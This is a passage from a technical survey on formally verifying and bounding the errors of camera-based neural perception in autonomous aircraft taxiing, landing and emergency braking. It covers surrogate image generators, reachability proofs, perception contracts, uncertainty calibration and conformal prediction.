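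Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found strong evidence that light matters in this way. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a separate table for each. The network's heading accuracy was 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones. They then calculated the chance of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and heading straight.

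| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at each step | 0.307 |

The last row shows the original method, which pools all the images. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. An operator who saw only the pooled figure might reject a system that works fairly well in good light, or fail to see that it should not be used in the dark.

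Separate tables also make it possible to limit the risk when nobody knows in advance how the light will change. If the chance of failure in each block of 20 steps is at most $\epsilon$, whatever the light, then over $k$ blocks it is at most

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k$$

This holds only if the aircraft starts each block in a condition for which the limit $\epsilon$ was proved. For bright light alone, Watson and colleagues proved a limit of 1% per block, or 9.6% over ten blocks. For any mixture of bright and dark, the limit was 30.6% per block, or more than 50% over two blocks. They warn against taking these figures literally because the model is so simplified. The model still assumes that errors are independent within each kind of light, so it misses shared causes that nobody has modelled separately, such as a dirty lens.

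### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Even if errors are independent, a table based on a limited number of images is uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but they could do so for at most four steps within their two-hour limit. Without intervals, a 30-step calculation took less than a tenth of a second.

To get even that far, they removed from the model every error that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the model treats this mistake as impossible, although by the rule of three it could happen in up to 0.14% of images. Including such errors made very little difference in the one case they could check, which covered three steps.

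An interval Markov model accounts for uncertainty by giving each transition probability as a range. The model checker then looks for the least safe combination of values within those ranges. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds such a model for emergency braking with an object detector, dividing the distance to an obstacle into short stretches.

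Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in all 200 images from one stretch. With 95% confidence, its miss rate there is at most 1.5%. If the model has 40 stretches and all the limits must hold at once with 95% confidence, each needs a confidence of 99.875%, and the limit for this stretch rises to 3.3%. The detection rate can also change within a stretch. In one simulated example from Cleaveland and colleagues, it falls from 50% at 35 m to 38% at 40 m, so a single average would be too optimistic for part of the stretch. They estimate this change and widen the range for the detection rate to account for it. Shorter stretches need less widening but contain fewer images.

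The method was tested in the driving simulator CARLA with the detector YOLO11. The car approached an obstacle from 50 m away at 20 m/s, and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The full interval model gave a range that contained the true probability of safety for every stretch length tested, while models with single probabilities never did. This is good evidence for using intervals, but it comes from one obstacle and one braking system, and the guarantee still depends on correctly estimating how detection changes with distance.

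### Checking the model in a new environment

An interval model built from images of one airport may not hold at another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how likely the model is to hold in a new environment. The method first builds an interval model and calculates a lower limit on the probability of safety. It then uses data from the new environment to estimate, for each state, the probability that the network's true error rates in that environment lie within the model's ranges.

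For example, suppose the original data put the detection rate in one state between 80% and 90%. In the new environment, the network detects the object in 84 of 100 images. If all detection rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate is within that range is about 0.8. If the network detects the object in only 60 images, the probability is practically zero. The final guarantee consists of the probability that the model fits the new environment and a limit on the risk if it does. When that probability is low, an engineer can see that the risk limit provides little assurance.

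The method worked well in a simple simulated task in which an agent moves to a target. In four tests in the original environment, the probability of a fit was between 0.65 and 0.78. The probability was zero in all ten altered environments, where the agent reached the target in at most 50.5% of runs. But Peper and colleagues tested only large changes. They left out smaller ones, which an operator is most likely to overlook, because they could not say with confidence whether the model should still apply.

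Those figures are medians over all states. Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with little data made the worst case too unstable to be useful. However, up to half the states can fit badly without affecting the median, and these might include the rarely visited positions near the edge of a taxiway. The formal guarantee applies to the more cautious worst-case version. The safety limit can also depend heavily on how finely the model divides space. In the same task, halving the width of each cell raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0.036 to 0.9998.

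Peper and colleagues have tested the method only on this task and on a standard exercise in which a car must climb a hill, not on an aircraft. Their model samples the environment independently at every time step, so it can detect that errors have become more common at a new airport, but not that they now come in longer sequences. Engineers would have to record whole taxi runs and count how often one error follows another to detect that change.

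## Proving closed-loop safety with a model of the camera

A proof of closed-loop safety must cover every starting position in a range and every image the camera could return along the way, whereas a simulation covers only one starting position under one set of conditions. Engineers have equations for the vehicle's motion, and verifiers can analyse the arithmetic of a small network, but no equation gives the set of images a camera could produce 2 m from a centre line. Researchers have tried to get around this problem by training a network to generate the images, by calculating them from geometry, and by leaving the camera out and proving safety for any estimate within stated limits.

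### A generator in place of the camera

A perception surrogate is a generative model that produces images from a vehicle's state and replaces the camera during the analysis. Katz and colleagues built one for TinyTaxiNet. They collected 10,000 images in the X-Plane flight simulator along a 200 m stretch of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 m from the centre line and turned up to 30 degrees either way. They reduced these images to TinyTaxiNet's 128 grey pixels and used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network learns to generate images that a second network, trained to tell generated images from originals, will classify as originals.

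The generator takes four numbers: the cross-track error, the heading error and two latent variables. The latent variables have no fixed meaning but account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. To make verification easier, the researchers trained a smaller network to imitate the generator. When they trained a small network directly as a GAN, it appeared to produce only views from between the dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out much of the paint.

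TinyTaxiNet can take the generator's output as its input, so engineers can join the two networks into one. The combined network turns the four numbers into estimates, and the steering law turns the estimates into a steering angle. The engineers only have to give a range for each of the four numbers, rather than describe every image that looks like a runway.

The proof divides positions and headings into 128 by 128 cells, each about 0.17 m by 0.47 degrees. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network can produce. The motion equations then give a box containing every position and heading the aircraft could reach next. For example, suppose the aircraft is between 2 and 2.2 m from the line with a heading error between 0 and 0.5 degrees, and its estimates are perfect. The steering law gives angles between −1.85 and −1.48 degrees. After one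 second, the position is between 2 and 2.24 m, and the heading error is between 0 − 1.85 = −1.85 and 0.5 − 1.48 = −0.98 degrees. The program records every cell this box touches.

To find the safe starting cells, the program first marks all cells more than 10 m from the line, which are off the runway. It then marks every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked cell, and repeats this until there are no new cells to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway. One that starts in a marked cell may or may not leave it, because the boxes are larger than necessary.

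Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells are near the edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. They also calculated the reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could be in at a given time. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

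This guarantee covers every image that the generator can produce with latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8. The researchers had trained it with values from −1 to 1, but narrowed the range after they found unrealistic images near the ends in their first results. To check coverage, they calculated how far each training image is from the nearest image the generator can produce, and narrowing the range made little difference. But this check cannot detect conditions missing from the training images. For instance, the proof does not cover other times of day, and Boeing's larger network consistently failed in the dim light of early morning.

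### Where the analysis loses precision

In the example above, the calculated box of headings is twice as wide as the true range, which is −1.63 to −1.20 degrees. Its upper end combines the largest heading error with the weakest steering, but the controller steers harder when the heading error is larger. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this overestimate one-step error. Rounding each box up to whole cells adds more error at every step, which they call multi-step error.

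Analysing the motion equations together with the networks reduces the one-step error because it preserves the link between each state and its steering angle. Unrolling the loop reduces the multi-step error by treating two or three successive steps as one large network and rounding only at the end. For the taxiing aircraft, the original method gave a final region of 661 cells. Linking states to steering angles reduced it to 383 cells, and unrolling two steps reduced it to 240, but the computing time rose from 51 hours for one step to 3,955 hours for two.

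### The emergency-braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder problem, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image and a second network sets the brakes. The car must stop before the distance reaches zero. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

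Analysing one step at a time could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 m from the obstacle and barely moving. At 0.3 m/s, a car moves 1.5 cm in one step, which is enough to reach the next cell. The program must then treat the car as possibly anywhere in that cell, including its far side, 0.6 m closer to the obstacle. Repeated 20 times a second, this rounding makes the car appear to approach at 12 m/s.

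Unrolling three steps proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations starting in 3,463 others ended in crashes, and 3,868 remained undecided. Cai and colleagues then reduced the control rate from 20 to 5 times a second. The share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the program rounded less often, but the number of cells that led to crashes rose by 4.4%. The slower controller was easier to verify but slightly less safe, so the share of cells proved safe is a poor basis for choosing between designs.

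In September 2026, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, settled all the remaining cells of the greyscale version. Their procedure first looks for crashes by simulating 5,000 random starts in each cell. Where it finds none, it calculates forwards from the start and splits any cell whose result is too imprecise. If this is not enough, it calculates backwards from a collision to show that none of the states reached so far can lead to one. The backward step decided 3,774 of the 6,536 cells proved safe.

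| Version and year of result | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, 2024 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, 2026 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, 2026 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The greyscale result took 1,043 hours of GPU time, almost all on cells the earlier method had left undecided. The 3,464 cells with crashes mostly reflect the limits of the brakes. With full braking of 7.93 m/s², a car at 30 m/s needs 57 m to stop. No controller could prevent a collision in about 32% of the range of distances and speeds. A cell also counts as unsafe if even one point in it leads to a crash.

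### World models with physical inputs

The greyscale proof covers every image that a GAN can produce with four latent variables between −0.01 and 0.01, but no one can say which weather or lighting conditions this range corresponds to. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues therefore trained a different surrogate, which they call a stochastic world model. The car's distance from the obstacle determines the geometry of the image, and the sun's elevation, from 0 to 90 degrees, adjusts its brightness and colour. An engineer can compare this range of elevations with the system's operational design domain.

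The world model has 28,591 parameters, and training it on frames from simulated drives took about 30 seconds. It scored 0.82 on new frames on a standard measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1. The GAN for the colour version has 130 times as many parameters and scored 0.49.

The analysis lets the sun's height change at every step, so the proof covers every possible sequence of lighting, including unrealistic ones. The proof therefore does not need the assumption of independent errors that weakened the probability tables for TaxiNet. The procedure settled more than 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. All but three of the 1,825 undecided cells had not yet been analysed, and the researchers estimate that completing the benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

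This result used a convolutional perception network, which processes small neighbouring areas of the image. The original colour benchmark used attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of an image and is much harder to bound. In a separate comparison on the colour world model, each proved cell took about 5 minutes with the convolutional network and 58 minutes with the full-size attention network. The convolutional network was easier to verify but gave worse distance estimates, with an average error of 0.38 m compared with 0.17 m for the attention network.

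In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove latent variables. They argue that these variables make the verifier consider images that the camera would never produce. On four simulated tasks, their bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a GAN. But their model generates only one image for each state, so the proof does not cover changes in lighting. They also train the model so that the controller responds to a generated image as it would to the original. This is sensible, since only the controller's command affects the vehicle, but giving this aim too much weight in training fits the model to one particular controller instead of the camera.

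### Calculating images from geometry

Runways have known dimensions, so engineers can calculate where a runway's edges should appear in an image. In the simplest camera model, a point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears $FX/Z$ pixels from the centre of the image, where $F$ is the focal length in pixels. If $F$ is 300, the edge of a runway 40 m wide appears 7.5 pixels from the centre at a distance of 800 m, and 15 pixels at 400 m.

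Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, turned this geometry into a neural network whose weights they calculated instead of training. A pixel is 1 if a runway edge crosses it and 0 otherwise. Testing for a crossing requires absolute values, which ReLUs can compute exactly:

$$|z| = \max(0, z) + \max(0, -z)$$

ReLUs cannot divide by $Z$ exactly, so the researchers describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image. For an ideal camera, the network then produces exactly the right pixels. For each line, it needs 68 neurons per pixel, or 17,408 for a 16-by-16-pixel image.

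They joined this network to a landing controller and divided the aircraft's possible states into 4,096 regions. They used the motion equations to calculate how far the controller's command could vary within a region without making the landing unsafe. A verifier then checked this limit, taking an average of 76 seconds per region. They verified that the aircraft avoids one unsafe combination of distance, height and pitch over 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The proof treats the camera model as exact, but its images contain only two lines, with no noise, tyre marks or clouds.

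Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extend the geometry to any flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking. They train a network to estimate the camera's position and orientation from calculated images, and test it on a regular grid of positions and orientations. Their bound on the error at any point, on or off the grid, is

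$$\text{error} \le (\delta+\eta)(L_c L_n + 1) + L_n \bar n + \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error on the grid and $\eta$ is the grid spacing. Two camera positions can produce the same image only if they are at most $\delta$ apart. $L_c$ limits how quickly the image changes as the camera moves, and $L_n$ limits how quickly the estimate changes with the image. The noise limit $\bar n$ is the square root of the number of pixels that may be wrong. If $\delta$ and $\eta$ are both 0.01, $L_cL_n$ is 20, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and there is no noise, the bound is 0.02 × 21 + 0.1 = 0.52, about five times the largest error on the grid.

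The bound holds only while the whole object is in view and the noise stays within its limit, so it does not cover a large obstruction or a general change in light. Santa Cruz and colleagues estimate $\delta$ from sampled positions, so its value is not proved for the positions between them. The assumption that $L_c$ is finite may also fail for black-and-white images, in which a tiny movement can flip a whole pixel. Even a sound bound on the estimate does not show that the controller can tolerate an error of that size.

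### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies, for each true state $x$, the set $E(x)$ of estimates that the network may output there. Engineers then look for an invariant, which is a set $S$ of safe states that the vehicle cannot leave while the network keeps to the contract:

$$\text{if } x \in S \text{ and } \hat x \in E(x), \text{ then } \text{next}(x,\hat x) \in S$$

If the vehicle starts in $S$, it is still in $S$ after one step and therefore after any number of steps, and the proof uses no images.

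The simulated Cessna, with one image a second, is simple enough to work out such a contract by hand. Errors of $e_p$ metres in the estimated distance and $e_\theta$ degrees in the estimated heading change the steering angle by

$$d = 0.74\,e_p + 0.44\,e_\theta$$

Let $S$ contain every state in which the aircraft is within Boeing's limit of 1.5 m, so $|p| \le 1.5$, and in which $s = \theta + 2.52p$ is between −3.78 and 3.78. The condition on $s$ prevents the aircraft from pointing outwards at the edge. At $p = 1.5$, for instance, it allows only headings from −7.56 degrees to 0. For small angles, the steering law and motion model become

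$$p \leftarrow 0.78\,p + 0.0873\,s, \qquad s \leftarrow 0.78\,s - 0.186\,p - d$$

The next $p$ is at most 0.78 × 1.5 + 0.0873 × 3.78, which is 1.5. The next $s$ is at most 0.78 × 3.78 + 0.186 × 1.5 + $|d|$, or 3.23 + $|d|$, which stays within 3.78 if $|d|$ is at most 0.55. By symmetry, the same holds on the other side of the line. The contract therefore requires that the errors never change the steering angle by more than 0.55 degrees. Errors of 0.5 m and 0.4 degrees are acceptable.

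This contract is conservative, and a more complicated set $S$ would allow larger errors. But a constant steering error of 1.11 degrees would hold the aircraft 1.5 m from the line, so no contract of this form could allow a larger error. Kadron and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was within 1 m and 5 degrees of the true values, which allows a steering error of 2.94 degrees. With this controller, a network could therefore meet their tolerance in every image and still break Boeing's limit.

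A test team can check a contract on single labelled images by calculating $d$ for each one. If none of 11,108 independent images breaks the contract, the rule of three limits the violation rate to 0.027%. For a taxi run of 100 images from the same distribution, the chance of any violation is at most 100 times that, or 2.7%. This bound holds even if violations cluster together, because it is the sum of the chances for the individual images. The proof covers how errors build up over time, so the team only has to estimate how often the error on an image exceeds the contract's limit. Santa Cruz and colleagues note that existing contract methods give probabilistic guarantees, whereas their own bound is meant to hold for every image that meets its conditions.

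### Deriving the weakest assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues showed how to derive such a contract automatically for a simplified model of TaxiNet's controller and aircraft. The model has the same three headings and failure conditions as the one behind the probability tables, but only three positions (left, centre and right), giving nine possible estimates. The researchers first confirmed that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct. They then let the estimates take any value, traced each failure backwards, and ruled out the estimates that made it unavoidable. This left the weakest assumption, which permits exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe.

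When the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, all nine estimates are acceptable, because the controller can still correct a single wrong turn. When it is on the right and heading right, only a left turn is safe, and only three estimates produce one: "centre, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "right, heading right". The first two are wrong but harmless. An accuracy score would still count them as errors, along with the wrong estimates on the centre line that the controller can correct.

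These rules can guide testing and training, but they refer to the aircraft's true state, which is unknown in operation. The researchers therefore derived a stricter version that uses only the sequence of estimates and could run on board as a monitor. The monitor stays manageable as the model becomes finer. With 303 possible estimates, it needed 301 states and took 82 seconds to calculate. However, it would often intervene. Using TaxiNet's measured error rates, they found that the probability of breaking the assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks.

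The proof relies on the simplified model of the aircraft, but it holds in any weather, for any camera and for any network that satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a real network does so.

### What a proof about a surrogate is worth

No formal guarantee links any of these learned surrogates to a real camera, as Akinwande and colleagues and Geng and colleagues both acknowledge. Both groups trained their models on simulated images and measured how closely they matched other simulated images on average. A surrogate can match well on average and still leave out the rare image that causes a crash. A surrogate that produces less variety is also easier to verify, which creates an awkward incentive to leave variety out. A sceptic could reasonably prefer a modest test with a real camera to a complete proof about generated images of 32 by 32 pixels.

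The proofs are still useful for finding faults. When the analysis finds a crash, engineers can try to reproduce it from the same starting state in a full simulator or on a test track. Akinwande and colleagues cite a study in which failures found in a world model also occurred in the real system. A large undecided region is weaker evidence of a fault, since the analysis may just be imprecise.

Such a proof can also support a claim about the real vehicle if engineers treat its intermediate results as conditions the vehicle must meet. The method of Katz and colleagues uses the generator only to calculate a range of steering angles for each cell. The conclusion therefore holds for any camera and lighting that keep the steering angle within those ranges, whether or not the generated images look real. A team could taxi a real aircraft, record its true position with an accurate satellite receiver,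 and check whether each steering command falls within the range for that cell. Any commands outside the range, such as those given in early-morning light, would show the team where the proof does not apply. Even if every command falls within its range, the usual limits of test data still apply.

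## Uncertainty estimates and conformal prediction

In operation, the true position is unknown, so the error in a network's estimate for the current image is also unknown. The component can output a measure of uncertainty with each estimate. A filter can then give uncertain estimates less weight, and the controller can slow the vehicle when the uncertainty is large. This helps only if the stated uncertainty matches the errors that occur.

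### Scores, probabilities and sets

Many detectors compute a box's confidence score by multiplying two network outputs, one for whether the box contains any object and one for the object's class. A score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such boxes are correct. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, warn that the score often overstates or understates the real uncertainty.

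A probability is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 90% of the boxes with a probability of 0.9 contain a real object. Engineers can then set the confidence threshold according to how bad each type of error is. Suppose they consider one missed object as bad as $\lambda$ false alarms. If a box contains a real object with probability $p$, the expected loss, measured in false alarms, is $\lambda p$ for dropping the box and $1-p$ for keeping it. The detector should therefore keep the box when $p$ is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 9$, it keeps every box with a probability of at least 0.1. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) propose this rule for bad weather in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*.

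A guaranteed set is a range of distances, an enlarged box or a list of classes that contains the truth with a frequency chosen in advance. Conformal prediction produces such sets for any network, even if its scores are uncalibrated, as long as the calibration data are comparable to the operational data.

### Predicted variance and ensembles

A regressor can output two numbers for each quantity, an estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The labels contain only the true value $y$, but the training program can still teach the network a suitable $\sigma$ by minimising

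$$\text{loss} = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma$$

If the estimate is 2 m off, the loss is 2 for a $\sigma$ of 1 m, 1.19 for 2 m and 1.51 for 4 m. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the size of the error, so the network learns to output a large $\sigma$ for the kinds of image on which it makes large errors. A network that overfits makes small errors on its training images, so its $\sigma$ will be too small on new images.

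An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. If five networks place an aircraft between 0.9 and 1.1 m from the centre line, their average is more believable than if they place it anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5 m. Zouzou and colleagues point out that training several networks takes a lot of computation. Dropout sampling needs less training because it runs one network several times with different neurons switched off at random, but the repeated runs take time on board. Networks trained on the same images can also make the same error, such as identifying a runway edge line as the centre line, so their estimates can agree and still be wrong.

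### Measuring calibration

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value should lie within one predicted standard deviation of the network's estimate in 68% of images and within two in 95%. Testers count how often the true value falls within the predicted range at many such levels. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the network predicts, for example, only about 60% of the true values fall within one predicted standard deviation.

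Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. A regressor that always outputs zero, with a standard deviation equal to the spread of aircraft around the centre line, is calibrated but useless for steering. Testers therefore also measure sharpness, which is how narrow the predicted distributions are.

Uncertainty estimates can be well calibrated on average and still fail in one condition. Suppose 10% of test images show fog, and a regressor's 90% intervals contain the true value in 95.6% of clear images but only 40% of foggy ones. Overall coverage is about 90%, although the intervals miss the true value in most foggy images.

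### A landing system that estimates its uncertainty

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks to locate the four corners of a runway and estimate a standard deviation for each coordinate. For each corner, the network assigns a weight to every cell of a coarse grid and takes the weighted average of the cells' positions. On 1,261 LARD images, three networks of this design had mean errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 for the same networks with a conventional output stage. The networks of this design processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

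The predicted uncertainties were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing the standard deviations by about 20%. They split the images at random, so the same runways almost certainly appear in both the training and the validation data. Accuracy may be worse on a new runway or with a real camera.

An error of one pixel can matter a great deal or very little. With a focal length of 300 pixels, a runway 40 m wide appears 15 pixels wide from 800 m away. At that distance its apparent width changes by only 0.019 pixels for each metre the aircraft moves forward, so an uncertainty of one pixel in the width becomes 53 m in the distance. The same uncertainty in the runway's sideways position in the image becomes only 2.7 m. For all coordinates together, the calculation is

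$$\Sigma_{\text{pose}} = \left(J^\top \Sigma_{\text{px}}^{-1} J\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{px}}$ contains the variances and correlations of the pixel errors, and $J$ gives how many pixels each coordinate moves when the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) changes slightly. The result, $\Sigma_{\text{pose}}$, contains the variances and correlations of the pose errors.

An earlier simulation study, *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024), found that this calculation takes 0.4 milliseconds and is well calibrated if the pixel errors are normally distributed. It failed when a quarter of the errors came from a distribution three times as wide. It was also overconfident when it treated errors at different corners as independent but they were correlated, and the researchers had seen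 such correlations in real measurements. On one real approach, combining successive estimates in a Kalman filter halved the uncertainty. The estimates stayed calibrated for each coordinate separately but not for the three-dimensional position.

### An integrity check from satellite navigation

Satellite receivers use receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which compares redundant measurements. Valentin and colleagues adapted it to runway corners. Four corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation have only six unknowns, so not every set of corners is consistent with the runway's known shape. The software finds the pose that fits best, calculates where the corners should then appear, and divides each difference between the detected and calculated coordinates by its predicted standard deviation. In images without a fault, the sum of the squares, after a correction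 for the fitting, follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Rejecting every estimate whose sum exceeds 9.2 would therefore cause false alarms in 1% of those images.

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The researchers simulated the same fault in all the validation images, and the sums were clearly separated from those of the normal estimates. This is good evidence that the check detects large faults of this kind, but they tested only one size. If all four corners shift to the right by five pixels, a small change in the aircraft's heading explains the shift almost perfectly, and the check passes. The check also depends on the predicted standard deviations, which may be far too small on an unfamiliar image.

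Passing the check therefore does not limit the error. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) add a limit, called a protection level, in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*. It holds with a stated probability even if the check has missed a fault. The pilot or autopilot may use the estimate only while the protection level is below the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation. For example, if a corner fault occurs in one image in 1,000 and engineers allow one dangerous undetected error in ten million images, the check may dangerously miss at most one fault in 10,000.

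Without assumptions about possible faults, the protection level would be infinite, because some combinations of errors produce exactly the same measurements as a different pose. Engineers therefore have to list the faults they consider and estimate how often each occurs. Satellite operators have decades of fault records, but nobody has comparable records for runway-detecting networks. Flight data can help. For example, *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) adds uncertainty outputs to an existing corner detector and compares the resulting aircraft positions with differential GPS.

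### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not require errors to follow a normal distribution. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction. Developers set aside $n$ labelled images that they did not use for training. For a regressor $f$, they calculate the residual $R_i = |f(x_i)-y_i|$ for each image and sort the residuals from smallest to largest. To miss the truth with probability at most $\alpha$, they take the residual at rank

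$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this residual is $q$, the interval for a new image is $f(x)-q$ to $f(x)+q$.

The proof assumes only that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent images from the same conditions satisfy this. The new residual is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. If no two residuals are equal, this probability is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, so the intervals are not much wider than necessary.

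Suppose nine calibration images give residuals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6 m. For 80% coverage, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so $q$ is the eighth residual, 0.9 m. If the next estimate is 1.2 m, the interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1 m. For 90% coverage, the rank is 9 and the interval widens, running from −0.4 to 2.8 m. For 95% coverage, the rank is 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there is no tenth residual, so only an infinite interval guarantees the coverage.

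A finite interval requires the miss rate $\alpha$ to be at least $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration images. A miss rate of one in a million therefore requires 999,999 images, or more than 11 days of recording at one image a second. Even then, $q$ is the largest of almost a million residuals, so a single badly wrong label could make the interval useless.

The basic interval has the same width in sunshine and in rain. Developers can make it adapt by dividing each residual by the network's predicted $\sigma$, computing $q$ from these ratios, and multiplying $q$ by the $\sigma$ predicted for the new image. If $q$ is 2, the interval extends 0.4 m to each side when $\sigma$ is 0.2 m and 2 m when $\sigma$ is 1 m. The overall guarantee holds even if the predicted $\sigma$ values are poor, but the intervals are then wider than necessary or their widths don't match the difficulty of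 the images.

### Boxes and missed objects

For a detector, the residual can be the largest distance by which any edge of the true box lies outside the predicted box. If the object extends 4 pixels beyond the left edge of the predicted box and 1 pixel beyond the bottom, the residual is 4 pixels. The software then moves every edge of a new predicted box outwards by $q$.

Andéol and colleagues tried this on railway signals, using 3,414 images from videos of 41 French lines and a target of 90%. For a YOLOv5 detector fine-tuned on these images, lengthening the sides of the boxes by about a third covered 94% of the signals that the detector had found. When they required that at most 10% of all signals in an image be left uncovered on average, including those the detector had missed, the sides had to become 13 times as long. For two of the three detectors that they had not fine-tuned, no margin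 was enough, because too many images had no box to enlarge.

Zouzou and colleagues enlarged the predicted boxes around runways in LARD images, because a second network has to find all four runway corners inside the box. Their two detectors had a mean average precision of 97% and 98%, but this fell to about 1% when a box also had to contain the whole runway to count as correct. Adding margins averaging 7 to 12 pixels raised it to between 53% and 57%. The enlarged boxes fully contained 74% to 77% of the runways, meeting the researchers' 70% target. A landing system would need a much higher target, and therefore larger margins.

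Controlling missed objects requires a separate step, because no margin can enlarge a box that the detector has discarded. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, first lower the confidence threshold until

$$\frac{\text{total loss on the calibration images} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

In one version, an image has a loss of 1 if the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are objects, and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration images and an $\alpha$ of 2%, at most 19 calibration images may have too few boxes. The calculation assumes the worst result for the new image, which brings the total to 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Two more steps choose a margin for the boxes and a set of possible classes for each object.

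With a 2% limit for the first step, the detector DETR kept an average of 26 boxes per image on everyday photographs. The method does not limit false detections, so a car that braked for every box might be unusable even though the guarantee held.

### Actions that are safe for every possible state

A controller that receives a set of possible states has to choose a single action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* tests a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions, on a simulated robot following a taxiway centre line. For each of the 15 combinations of position and heading, the researchers calculated which actions keep the risk of failure over the next few steps below a limit. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the predicted set. If the robot could be on the line or to the right of it and heading right, it may have to turn left.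 If it could be at either edge and heading outwards, no action is acceptable in both states, so the robot gets stuck.

The researchers collected 5,500 images, used 15% of them for calibration, and used a model checker to calculate the results for up to 30 steps. Failure was generally less likely with the predicted sets than with a shield that relied on a single estimate. With 95% coverage, the robot was also more likely to complete its run. At 99% and 99.5% it failed even less often, but the sets were larger and it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

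The proved guarantee is much weaker than these results. It assumes perfect perception, and its limit on the total risk grows with every step, like the one Watson and colleagues calculated for blocks of bright and dark images. With a risk of at most 10% per action, the strictest setting tested, the limit reaches 96% after 30 steps. With imperfect perception, the researchers have not yet proved a guarantee even for a single action. One obstacle is that they calibrated on randomly placed robots, while a shielded robot visits some positions more often than others. They suggest collecting new calibration images with the shielded robot and repeating the process.

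### From the average image to a foggy journey

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all images and all calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90%, the true coverage for a particular set usually lies between 88% and 92%. More calibration images reduce this variation but do not make coverage equal in every condition. Andéol and colleagues (2025) note that a guarantee for each individual image is impossible without further assumptions.

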